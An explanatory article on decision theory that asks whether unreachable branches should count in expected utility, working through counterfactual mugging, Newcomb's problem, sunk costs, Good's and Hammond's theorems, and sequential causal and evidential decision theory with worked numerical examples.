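# Does a decision, once made, fix which branch counts for expected utility?

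## What is a branch, and what could fix which one counts?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the largest sum. When an agent chooses more than once, some of the things that could have happened are no longer possible by the second choice. The agent may have seen how a coin fell, spent money it cannot recover, or decided on a course of action. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether possibilities that have been ruled out should still enter the sum.

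### Trees, plans and expected utility

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in time order, with an outcome at the end of each path. For example, someone can pay $10 on Monday for a ticket to an open-air concert on Saturday. On Saturday it rains or stays dry, with equal probability, and the ticket-holder then chooses whether to go or stay at home. The concert is worth $50 to this person if it is dry and is $10 worse than an evening at home if it rains, and utility equals dollar value.

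A node is a point where the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. This tree has four: the purchase, the weather, the choice on a dry Saturday and the choice on a wet one. A branch is one path through the tree, or the part of the tree that follows from one choice or chance event. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses the word for "an entire possible course of events", and in that sense the concert tree has five branches. Not buying the ticket leads to $0. Buying it leads to +$40 (dry, go), −$10 (dry, stay), −$20 (wet, go) or −$10 (wet, stay). Once the rain starts, the two dry paths are closed branches, which means the agent can no longer reach them.

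A plan specifies what to do at every node the agent might reach. Much of the literature uses the term "policy", which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines as a map from observations to acts. For example, "Buy the ticket, go if it is dry, stay in if it is wet" is a plan, but "Buy the ticket and see" is not, because it doesn't specify what to do on Saturday.

A plan's value in advance (economists say *ex ante*) is its expected utility over all branches, using the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything. For the plan just described, this is ½ × $40 + ½ × (−$10) = $15. For buying the ticket and going whatever the weather, it is ½ × $40 + ½ × (−$20) = $10. An option's value at the node is its expected utility given everything the agent knows when it chooses. On a wet Saturday, this excludes the dry paths, so the value of staying in is −$10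 and the value of going is −$20.

Both calculations favour staying in when it rains. The $10 gap between the Saturday options becomes a $5 gap between the plans because rain had a probability of one half. The dry branch adds the same $20 to each plan, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Most everyday decisions work like this, and Soares and Fallenstein remark that choosing a whole plan and choosing after the observation are often equivalent.

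### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the two calculations give different answers. A predictor called Omega is completely honest and can work out what an agent would do even in a situation that never arises. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega explains the game and asks for the money.

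| Plan | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Value in advance | Value at the node, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better plan by $4,950. After tails, paying is the worse option by $100.

Nesov's case rules out the easy ways to resolve the conflict. An agent that had known of the game could have made a precommitment, an earlier step that binds it to a later act or penalises departing from it. Nesov's example is a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. But this agent did not know of the game in time to do this. The offer will never come again, so paying does not build a useful reputation, and the payment changes nothing else in the world. The conflict does not require a perfect predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with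 probability *r* whichever way the agent would act, then in advance paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is worth more when *r* exceeds 0.505.

This tree differs from the concert tree because the payoff on one side of the coin depends on what the agent would do on the other. Another LessWrong post, AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), describes this as a third kind of node, in addition to player nodes and nature nodes. The path from such a node depends on the player's strategy for some situation, whether or not the player has carried it out yet. Saturday's weather does not depend on what the ticket-holder would do in the rain, so the dry branch cancelled. The heads branch contributes $5,000 to the plan of paying and nothing to the plan of refusing. An agent that leaves out the heads branch gets a different answer, and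 whether it should do so is still disputed.

### Observing, acting and making up one's mind

In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss has ruled out the heads branch, and the agent has seen the result. The agent did not cause this result and cannot reverse it. The only question is whether the expected utility calculation should give heads the probability of one half that the agent assigned before the toss or the zero it assigns now.

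An agent can also close a branch by acting. Buying the ticket on Monday closes the branch on which the person keeps the $10. This is also irreversible, but it changes the outcomes that remain, because the buyer is now $10 poorer in all of them, whether they go or stay in. An act can also provide information. Someone who takes a reckless first step learns something about what sort of person they are, and a good predictor may have known it beforehand. Whether that information should affect the next choice is a separate question from whether heads still counts after the coin lands tails.

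Deciding on one option does not remove the others. If the ticket-holder decides on Friday to stay in if it rains, both options are still open on a wet Saturday. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a simple case of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a version in which a billionaire offers an agent a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes one day of painful illness and no lasting harm. The money depends only on the intention, and the agent will have received it or not hours before the time for drinking. Even if the agent manages to decide to drink the toxin, they can still choose not to drink it the next afternoon.

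It is then unclear what the decision has fixed. Spohn complains that most writers use "decision node" for the point where an agent acts, and so overlook the earlier event of deciding. On his strong reading, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision until the time comes and refusing to reconsider it. Someone who decides in that sense has only one path left, at least psychologically. Others think the agent may reopen a decision at any moment. On that view, every path from the node is as available as it was before the decision.

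A person can therefore answer the question differently for observations, acts and intentions without contradiction. They could hold that seeing tails removes heads from the sum and that buying a ticket removes the unbought alternative, while a resolution made on Friday removes nothing. Or they could hold that heads still counts after tails, but give Friday's resolution no weight of its own, on the ground that what matters is which plan was best, whether or not the agent adopted it. Defenders of resolute choice think that an agent should carry out the plan it earlier judged best, even where a fresh evaluation would favour something else. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen apply this to the toxin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think an agent who did well to adopt the plan of drinking is rationally required to drink.

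Counterfactual mugging, as Nesov tells it, involves only the observation, since the agent has neither acted nor decided anything before Omega appears. A verdict on that case therefore concerns chance events, and extending it to decisions requires a further argument.

### Conditioning and intervening

How an agent computes expected utility also depends on what it means to suppose that the agent performs an act. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Neal (2026) sets out its conditions in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A predictor examines a participant and predicts what the participant will choose. The predictor then puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1 million in an opaque box if it predicts that the participant will take only that box,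 but leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the participant will take both. After that, nobody can change the contents. The participant, who believes that the predictor is likely to be right, has ample time to think and then takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. According to Neal, fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on which choice is rational.

Conditioning means revising probabilities as if one had learned something. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls conditionalisation, is that an agent who becomes certain of a proposition should adopt the probabilities it previously held conditional on that proposition. Intervening means supposing that an act is set from outside, which changes its effects but not its causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates the difference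 with a genetic lesion that makes people more prone to both smoking and cancer. Learning that someone smokes raises the probability that they have the lesion, but making them smoke does not, because the lesion is a cause of smoking.

In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on an act and intervening to set it favour opposite choices. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assumes that the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time. Conditional on taking only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.95, so the expected gain is $950,000. Conditional on taking both boxes, the million is there with probability 0.05, so the expected gain is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. Under intervention, the participant has some probability *q* that the million is in the box, and setting the act from outside doesn't change *q* because the predictor has already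 acted. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Conditioning favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

Three theories build on these operations.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates its expected utility conditional on each act and chooses the act with the highest value. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the opaque box.

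An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on each act in turn and chooses the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem it takes both boxes.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) compares whole plans by their value in advance, then does what the best plan prescribes for its situation. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the opaque box, because the predictor would have rewarded a plan to do so.

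How an agent supposes an act is one matter, and what it does with its observations is another. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this visible in the formulas. With *U* for utility, *D* for the decision, *d* for a particular act and *obs* for what the agent has observed, the quantities to maximise are:

- EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *obs*]
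- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *obs*]

The "do" marks an intervention. Both theories are updateful because their formulas contain *obs*, which means the agent evaluates its options only after conditioning on everything it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues define updatelessness as leaving the observations out.

The disagreement between EDT and CDT over Newcomb's problem therefore does not carry over to counterfactual mugging. Once the agent updates on seeing tails, heads has probability zero, so paying costs $100 whether the agent conditions on paying or intervenes on it. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* notes that both kinds of agent refuse Omega at that point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Wei Dai first described UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent gives each side of the coin a weight of one half and keeps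 those weights after it learns how the coin fell, so it pays.

### Two simple positions

The simplest answer in favour of dropping closed branches is that only reachable branches count. Hammond (2026) makes this exact in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* by deleting every node except the one the agent has reached and those that follow it. The agent chooses in this continuation subtree as if the tree had begun there, without reference to any earlier plan or intention. The principle that a choice at a node should depend only on what can still be reached from it is called separability. On this position, a past decision matters only through its effect on the remaining tree, so the agent facing Omega compares −$100 with $0.

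The opposite answer is that all branches count, each weighted by its original probability. The agent finds the plan with the highest value in advance and follows it at whatever node it reaches. In AlephNeil's picture, ordinary updating greys out the branches that do not pass through the agent's present situation, while an updateless agent leaves them all in colour. The updateless agent facing Omega still compares $4,950 with $0, and neither the toss nor anything it has done or resolved since can change those figures.

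Some philosophers doubt that these positions conflict, since one ranks acts and the other ranks plans. Demski reports that view in *coherent care* and rejects it. He sees an agent as a collection of related decisions with a common purpose, so he thinks advice about single acts should not set those decisions against one another.

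## When does it make no difference whether unreachable branches are counted?

Counting the dry branch on a wet Saturday changed nothing in the concert example, but counting the heads branch in counterfactual mugging reversed the answer. A few lines of algebra show why unreachable branches usually drop out of the comparison, and when they matter.

### Why closed branches usually cancel

Take an agent that makes one observation and then acts. Let *o* stand for a possible observation, P(*o*) for its probability beforehand and π for a plan, so that π(*o*) is the act the plan prescribes after *o*. The plan's value in advance is a weighted sum of values at the nodes:

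V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × EU(π(*o*) | *o*)

The sum runs over every observation the agent might make. Now take a second plan, π′, that differs from π only after one particular observation, *k*, where π prescribes act *a* and π′ prescribes act *b*. All the other terms are the same in both sums, so they disappear when we subtract one from the other:

V(π) − V(π′) = P(*k*) × [EU(*a* | *k*) − EU(*b* | *k*)]

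If P(*k*) is above zero, the two sides have the same sign, so a change improves the choice at the node exactly when it improves the plan. The best plan in advance therefore prescribes a best act after every observation that could occur, and an agent that takes the best act at each node carries out a best plan.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin. On heads it picks A, worth 10, or B, worth 6. On tails it has no choice and receives *x*. Before the toss, A's expected utility is higher than B's by 0.5 × 4 = 2, and after heads it is higher by 4. The value of *x* affects neither comparison, however high or low it is.

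Now suppose *x* depends on what the agent would have picked on heads. Tails pays 0 if that is A and 20 if it is B.

| What tails pays | A, in advance | B, in advance | A, after heads | B, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* either way | 5 + *x*/2 | 3 + *x*/2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0 if the agent would pick A, 20 if it would pick B | 5 | 13 | 10 | 6 |

B is now better in advance, 13 to 5, while A is still better at the node, 10 to 6. The tails terms no longer cancel because they are no longer equal. With a fair coin, B is better in advance whenever choosing it raises the tails payment by more than the 4 it loses on heads. In counterfactual mugging, the corresponding figures are a gain of $10,000 and a cost of $100.

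When the agent chooses several times, the argument works backwards from the last choice. The agent finds the best act at each final decision node, treats that node as an outcome with the value of that act, and moves to the choice before it. Branches that the agent closes by acting are simpler than those closed by chance. A plan that includes buying the concert ticket gives probability zero to the branch on which the agent doesn't buy it, so that branch adds nothing to the plan's expected utility.

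### What the cancellation depends on

The observations must be defined so that the agent makes exactly one of them. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, the agent has picked box 1, and a host who knows where the prize is will open an empty box from the other two. "Box 2 is empty" and "box 3 is empty" each have probability two-thirds, and both are true if the prize is in box 1. If the agent used these as its observations, the weights would add up to four-thirds and the sum would not be the plan's value. The sum works with "the host opens box 2" and "the host opens box 3", because exactly one of these happens.

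The agent must also reach its new probabilities by conditioning, since otherwise the values at the nodes, weighted by their probabilities, do not sum to the value calculated in advance. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them update on the opposite of whatever they observe. The prisoner can make a good plan now but has good reason to expect their later self to evaluate its options using the wrong probabilities.

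For unreachable branches to make no difference, the probabilities of the observations must not depend on the plan. Suppose A pays 10 and B pays 6 after heads, and both pay 0 after tails, but the chance of heads is 0.2 if the agent would pick A and 0.8 if it would pick B. In advance, B is better, because A is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and B is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. After heads, A is better, because it is worth 10 and B is worth 6. The plan affects only the chance of heads, not the payoffs.

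We must also be able to swap one continuation for another after one observation without changing anything after the others. The tails payment of 0 or 20 violates this condition, as does any predictor that responds to plans. The condition can also fail without a predictor. Perea's *Consequentialism in dynamic games* points out that a player may care about what they or an opponent would have done in parts of the tree that play never reached. For example, someone who has received an apology may value it less if the friend would never have apologised unprompted. The same events then have different values depending on what the friend would have done on a closed branch.

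Memory matters for a similar reason. An agent that forgets how the coin fell has to do the same thing after heads as after tails, so it can't improve its plan one node at a time.

Finally, the node must have a probability above zero. Suppose the concert ticket costs $30 instead of $10. Buying it and going only if it is dry is then worth ½ × $20 + ½ × (−$30) = −$5, so the best plan is not to buy. A complete plan still has to specify what to do with a ticket on a wet Saturday. "Don't buy, but if you have a ticket, go out in the rain" and "Don't buy, but if you have a ticket, stay in when it rains" are both worth $0 in advance. An agent that somehow had a ticket in the rain would do worse by following the first plan than the second, although both were among the best plans in advance.

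The derivation assumes that the agent ranks plans by expected utility. If an agent ranks plans differently, unreachable branches may matter even when all these conditions hold.

### Sunk costs

Money already spent is an everyday example of an unreachable branch. In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody describes someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket two weeks ago but, on the night, would rather stay at home. If they had found the ticket in the street, they would stay at home without hesitation. Doody says an agent honours a sunk cost if it chooses one option but, all else being equal, would have chosen the other had it not paid the cost.

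Suppose this person values the opera at $20 and an evening at home at $30. If they found the ticket, those are the totals to compare. If they bought it for $100, the totals are −$80 and −$70. Staying at home is better by $10 in both cases.

Counting closed branches gives a person no reason to honour sunk costs, such as by sitting through an opera because they have paid $100 for the ticket. "Buy and go" and "buy and stay" both include the purchase, so the same $100 comes off both values in advance. The branch on which the person kept their money belongs to neither plan.

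A past cost cancels only if it takes the same amount of utility from every remaining option. If buying the ticket left the person without enough money for a taxi home, going out would now involve a long walk and staying in would not. Both calculations include this difference because it is between outcomes the person can still reach.

Doody thinks that honouring sunk costs can be reasonable. People feel pressure to do it when they spent the money on purpose and not using what they bought would expose the purchase as a mistake. They don't burn down their houses to get some use out of their fire insurance, and Doody would feel no pressure to use an opera ticket that a clerk had handed over by mistake in place of a $100 bill, although that money is just as irrecoverable. But someone who chose to buy the ticket can, by going to the opera, tell a plausible story in which their choices worked out.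 Doody argues that it is not unreasonable to care about such stories, because people depend on others who want reliable partners.

If the story is worth $15 to our ticket-holder, then going is worth $35 and not going is worth $30, before subtracting the ticket price from both, so they should go. This is consistent with the derivation, because the purchase changes the value of an outcome that is still available, and the value of going, as calculated in advance, rises by the same amount. Doody anticipates the complaint that this defends something other than honouring sunk costs, just as a large payment for poking yourself in the eye wouldn't show that eye-poking is sensible. The two calculations agree whether or not that complaint is right, so it doesn't affect the question of closed branches.

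### Free information cannot hurt, under similar conditions

The same sum explains why it is usually better to gather evidence before choosing. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the answer that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had already given related arguments.

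Good compares choosing now with making a free observation first. If the agent chooses now, it must use a single act whatever the observation would have been. If it looks first, it can choose the best act for each observation:

- choose now: max over acts of Σ P(*o*) × EU(*a* | *o*)
- look first: Σ P(*o*) × max over acts of EU(*a* | *o*)

The second quantity is never smaller, because the average of several maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. An agent that chooses without looking can use only plans that prescribe the same act after every observation, while an agent that looks can also use plans that vary the act with the observation. The agent gains by looking unless one act is best whatever it observes.

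Suppose the concert-goer already has a ticket and must decide in a windowless room. Going is worth ½ × $50 + ½ × (−$10) = $20 more than staying at home, so they go. Checking the weather first would add $5, the difference found earlier between going only if it is dry and going regardless.

The observation need not settle the question. Skyrms shows that Good's result survives when the agent expects only a shift in its probabilities, provided that it trusts the shift. This means that its present probability for rain, on the supposition that its later probability will be 0.9, is also 0.9. Suppose the concert-goer can listen at the door and is equally likely to end up with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for rain. At 0.9, going is worth 0.1 × $50 − 0.9 × $10 = −$4, so they stay in. At 0.1, it is worth $44, so they go. Listening first is therefore worth $22 on average, compared with $20 for going without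 listening.

Good's theorem also assumes that looking does not change what the agent observes. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When Bud Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to act sensibly on what it learns, which rules out someone who updates correctly and then compulsively picks the worst option.

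Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives cases where a rational agent would turn down free information. In one, someone would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if they don't know who the villain is. Looking up the ending would tell them who the villain is, but also that they now know it, and this second fact spoils the book whichever character is guilty. If each possible observation includes everything the agent would learn by looking, then every observation involves knowing the ending. The observations leave out the possibility of not knowing, so they don't divide up all the possibilities. Schwarz thinks that realistic cases always have this feature, if the agent learns an answer by conditioning on it. In most of them, knowing that one has learned the answer doesn't affect the outcome, so the omission does no harm.

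In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence about their contents, and has put $1 in that box. Someone else has looked inside and offers the agent a note naming a box, which the agent thinks is 90 per cent likely to be the right one. If the agent doesn't read the note, it can expect to get the dollar, since the psychologist put it in the box the agent would choose. If the agent reads the note, it follows it and expects $0.90. When the agent has no idea which box it would pick, each box has an expected value of $0.50. Good's formula uses that figure for the uninformed choice because it doesn't account for how the contents depend on what the agent would choose.

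Evidential decision theory (EDT) produces a more striking exception. Skyrms modifies Newcomb's problem by offering the agent a look inside the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor is just as accurate for people who receive this offer. An EDT agent that looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, to get the extra $1,000, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. With the 95 per cent predictor from the first section, the expected value is $51,000 for looking and $950,000 for declining and taking only the opaque box, so an EDT agent declines. The probability of seeing an empty box depends on what the agent does, so one of the conditions for the cancellation fails here as well.

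### Hammond's theorem

The argument so far has assumed expected utility and shown that closed branches cancel. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond instead derived expected utility from requirements on how an agent behaves across decision trees. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the result for trees in which the chance events have known probabilities.

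The theorem concerns a rule that names at least one acceptable move at every decision node of every tree. Hammond imposes four requirements:

1. The rule covers every logically possible finite decision tree.
2. The rule obeys separability, which Hammond calls consistency in continuation subtrees.
3. Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same distributions in both, however different the trees look.
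4. The rule is continuous. If a move stays acceptable while the probabilities in a tree approach some limit, it is acceptable at the limit too.

The second and third requirements together imply a property that decision theorists call independence, as the coin example shows. In one tree, the agent tosses the coin, receives *x* if it lands tails, and chooses between A and B if it lands heads. Under the second requirement, it chooses as if A and B were the whole problem. In another tree, it chooses before the toss between "A on heads, *x* on tails" and "B on heads, *x* on tails". Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so under the third requirement the agent must end up with the same one in both. It therefore prefers A to B exactly when it prefers the first lottery to the second, whatever *x* is. Independence is the cancellation of closed branches stated as a condition on preferences.

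A similar construction rules out circular preferences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Offered all three at once, it must accept at least one, say *a*. In a second tree, it first either takes *b* or moves on to a choice between *a* and *c*. If it moves on, it takes *c*, so it never ends up with *a*. But both trees offer the same three options, so by the third requirement *a* should be acceptable in both. The same contradiction arises if the agent accepts *b* or *c*.

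The first three requirements imply that the agent's choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, but they do not imply that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, an agent could care first about the probability of the best outcome and use the probability of the second-best only to break ties. No increase in the chance of the second-best outcome would make up for any loss in the chance of the best one. Unreachable branches make no difference to this agent's choices either, but no utility function represents its preferences. Continuity rules out such preferences, and an agent that satisfies it along with the first three requirements maximises expected utility.

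Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, proves a later version that also covers uncertain events without given probabilities. It adds a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle: if two prospects give the same results when an event occurs, the agent should compare them by what they give when it doesn't. Deriving both probabilities and utilities requires further conditions, including that the agent ranks consequences the same way in every state of the world.

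In both versions, every chance event in the tree must have a probability above zero. Suppose the coin had zero probability of landing heads. The lotteries built from A and B would both give *x* for certain, so the agent would have to be indifferent between them. By independence, it would also have to be indifferent between A and B, and likewise between any other pair of options. Hammond avoids this by removing zero-probability nodes from the tree.

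The theorem's force depends on whether an agent has to accept the requirements. Hammond calls consistency "almost tautological", because an agent that has reached a node faces only what follows it, and an earlier recommendation that differed no longer binds the agent. Someone who gives weight to earlier resolutions will disagree. Hammond replies that if keeping a resolution matters, then keeping or breaking it belongs among the consequences.

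That reply makes the theorem very flexible. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) presents a summary that Hammond approved, in which even regret and sunk costs can count as consequences. Hammond accepts that the third requirement becomes a tautology if consequences can include anything, and would rather argue about what should count as a consequence. So the theorem shows how an agent who meets the other requirements behaves once someone has settled which facts about the past are part of the outcome, but it does not show that an agent should ignore the past.

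The theorem also does not show that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options when it deliberates. In the comments on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the result concerns only how one can represent behaviour. If the rule accepts both options, the theorem represents them as equally good. An agent that found them impossible to compare and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way.

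The theorem also applies only to Hammond's trees, which assign a fixed probability to each chance move and a fixed consequence to each endpoint. The coin toss in which tails pays 0 or 20, depending on what the agent would do on heads, is not such a tree, because its tails endpoint has no single consequence. One can redraw it as a choice between two lotteries before the toss, and expected utility then favours B by 13 to 5. But the redrawn tree has no decision after heads, so the theorem does not settle what an agent should do if it first learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed, as in counterfactual mugging.

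## How do causal and evidential decision theory treat decisions already made?

In the trees of Hammond's theorem, every chance event has a fixed probability, so an agent learns nothing about those events from its own acts. In other problems, such as Newcomb's, an agent's acts can be evidence about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out what CDT and EDT recommend when such an agent chooses several times. In their account, both theories treat every past act as evidence. The theories differ on whether the act being chosen now also counts as evidence, and two versions of EDT differ on whether the acts the agent plans to take later count too.

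### Three ways to weigh an act

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that alternately acts and observes until a fixed last step. Each observation has a utility, and the agent wants the largest total. A hidden state of the world can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. The agent assigns probabilities to the hidden state, the observations and its own acts. It gives every available act a probability above zero, because it can't condition on an act with zero probability.

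Their simplest example has one step. An agent has a 0.5 probability of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. The agent is handed a kitten. Petting it is worth 1, and being ill is worth −10. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so an agent that pets it is infected with probability 0.8 and one that refrains is infected with probability 0.2. An EDT agent conditions on the act, so it values petting at 1 − 8 = −7 and refraining at −2, and leaves the kitten alone. A CDT agent treats the act as an intervention, which leaves the probability of infection at 0.5, so it values petting at 1 − 5 = −4 and refraining at −5, and pets the kitten.

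For several steps, let *h* be the history so far, meaning every act the agent has taken and everything it has observed. Let *a* be the next act, *e* the next observation and π the plan. Each theory values the act with a sum over the possible observations:

V(*h*, *a*) = Σ P(*e* | …) × [*u*(*e*) + V(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

Here *u*(*e*) is the utility of the observation, and V(*h*, *a*, *e*) is the value of continuing with the plan from that point. The theories fill in the probability differently:

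- Action-evidential: P(*e* | *h*, *a*)
- Policy-evidential: P(*e* | *h*, *a*, later acts follow π)
- Causal: P(*e* | *h*, do(*a*))

The agent works backwards from the last step. It adopts a plan only if the plan is time consistent, which means that after every history the prescribed act has the highest value, given what the plan prescribes afterwards. This excludes plans that the agent would abandon partway through.

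The formulas differ in the evidence the agent uses to infer the hidden state. A causal agent uses only the history. An action-evidential agent also uses the act it is considering, and a policy-evidential agent uses both of these and the rest of the plan. If only one hidden state is possible, there is nothing to infer, so the action-evidential and causal formulas agree.

### What the agent learns from its past acts

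All three formulas contain *h*, so even a causal agent draws conclusions from what it has done. Suppose an agent has petted the kitten and can now buy a cure for 6 before the illness starts. Before it petted the kitten, its probability of infection was 0.5 and the cure was worth 5. Petting the kitten is evidence of infection, so the probability is now 0.8 and the cure is worth 8, and the agent buys it under any of the three theories. The branch on which it left the kitten alone does not enter the calculation.

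An agent that knows its own mind may learn less about a prediction from its act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an argument by the philosopher Ellery Eells that applies when a choice and a prediction have a common cause. If that cause consists of the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent already knows them, then it learns nothing more about the prediction from its act. Eells concludes that an EDT agent that reflects on its evidence will take both of Newcomb's boxes.

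The causal formula has an odd consequence when the effects of the hidden state are delayed. Suppose the parasite causes illness one step after the agent meets the kitten, and there is no cure. When the formula is applied to that later step, the agent's choice is already part of the history, so the probability of infection is 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after refraining. Petting is therefore worth −7 and refraining −2, and the supposedly causal agent leaves the kitten alone. Everitt and colleagues' sequential examples do not show this, because the first act in each is equally likely whatever the hidden state.

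A causal theorist could avoid this by treating a planned act as an intervention throughout the plan, and as evidence only once the agent has taken it. The agent would then pet the kitten whether the illness was immediate or delayed. But its plans could become unstable. If the cure cost 6, the agent would plan to pet the kitten and not buy the cure, then decide to buy it after petting.

### Why there is only one causal version

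One could define a policy-causal theory that intervenes on every act in the plan. Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on the next act alone. Intervening on a later act gives no evidence about the hidden state and cannot affect the next observation, which comes before it. In the proof, the probabilities of later observations sum to one and drop out of the formula.

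An agent's later acts can be evidence about its present state. If an agent learns that it will refuse to pet a kitten next week, it learns something about whether it is infected today. An evidential theory must therefore specify whether the agent conditions on its next act or on everything it plans to do.

Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent usually cannot make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains, because most such plans are not time consistent. Once it was raining, the strange act would usually not be the best one, so the agent cannot adopt the plan.

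### Signing, looking and seeing a doctor

In one variation on Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that requires it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The second box contains $1,000, so even a CDT agent takes one box after signing. If the agent signs before the prediction, the predictor foresees this and puts in the million. Without the contract, the model assumes the million is there with probability one half. For the CDT agent, signing and taking one box is worth $700,000, while refusing and taking both is worth $501,000, so it signs. An EDT agent of either kind would take one box anyway. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the EDT agent values refusing the contract at $990,000, so it does not sign.

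After the prediction, the CDT agent does not sign. Let *q* be its probability that the million is in the box. Signing and taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* − $300,000, and refusing and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Refusing is better by $301,000 whatever *q* is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can say that it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to take one box. They judge the act given the agent's circumstances, including any past failure to prepare. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, rejects causal decision theory but grants that rewards for changing oneself do not prove much. If Omega paid millions to people who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false.

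In another variation, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The CDT agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes regardless. Both kinds of EDT agent avoid looking, as in the version by Skyrms described earlier. The policy-evidential calculation does give "look, then take one box whatever is there" a value of $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But policy-evidential agents, unlike updateless ones, condition on what they have seen, so an agent that saw the million would value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000. The plan is therefore not time consistent, and the agent cannot adopt it.

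The two versions of EDT disagree in a longer parasite problem. Before any kitten appears, the agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove the parasite if it has one. An agent that doesn't pay is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Both kinds of EDT agent would refuse to pet the kitten. An action-evidential agent learns nothing about its health from skipping the doctor, so it values skipping at about −4.3 and pays. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan not to pet a kitten, which it takes as a sign of health, so it values skipping at about −3.5 and does not pay.

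| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Contract before the prediction | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Option of looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten and doctor | See doctor, don't pet | Skip doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet |

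The disagreement about the doctor depends on the agent making a second choice even when no kitten appears. That choice has no effect and matches the agent's plan only half the time. Because the policy-evidential formula conditions on the agent's acts matching its plan, this halves the weight of the cases without a kitten, all of which involve infection. Without the second choice in those cases, an infected agent would match the plan slightly more often than a healthy one (0.84 against 0.8), because it would rarely meet a kitten to pet. Skipping the doctor would then be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would also pay.

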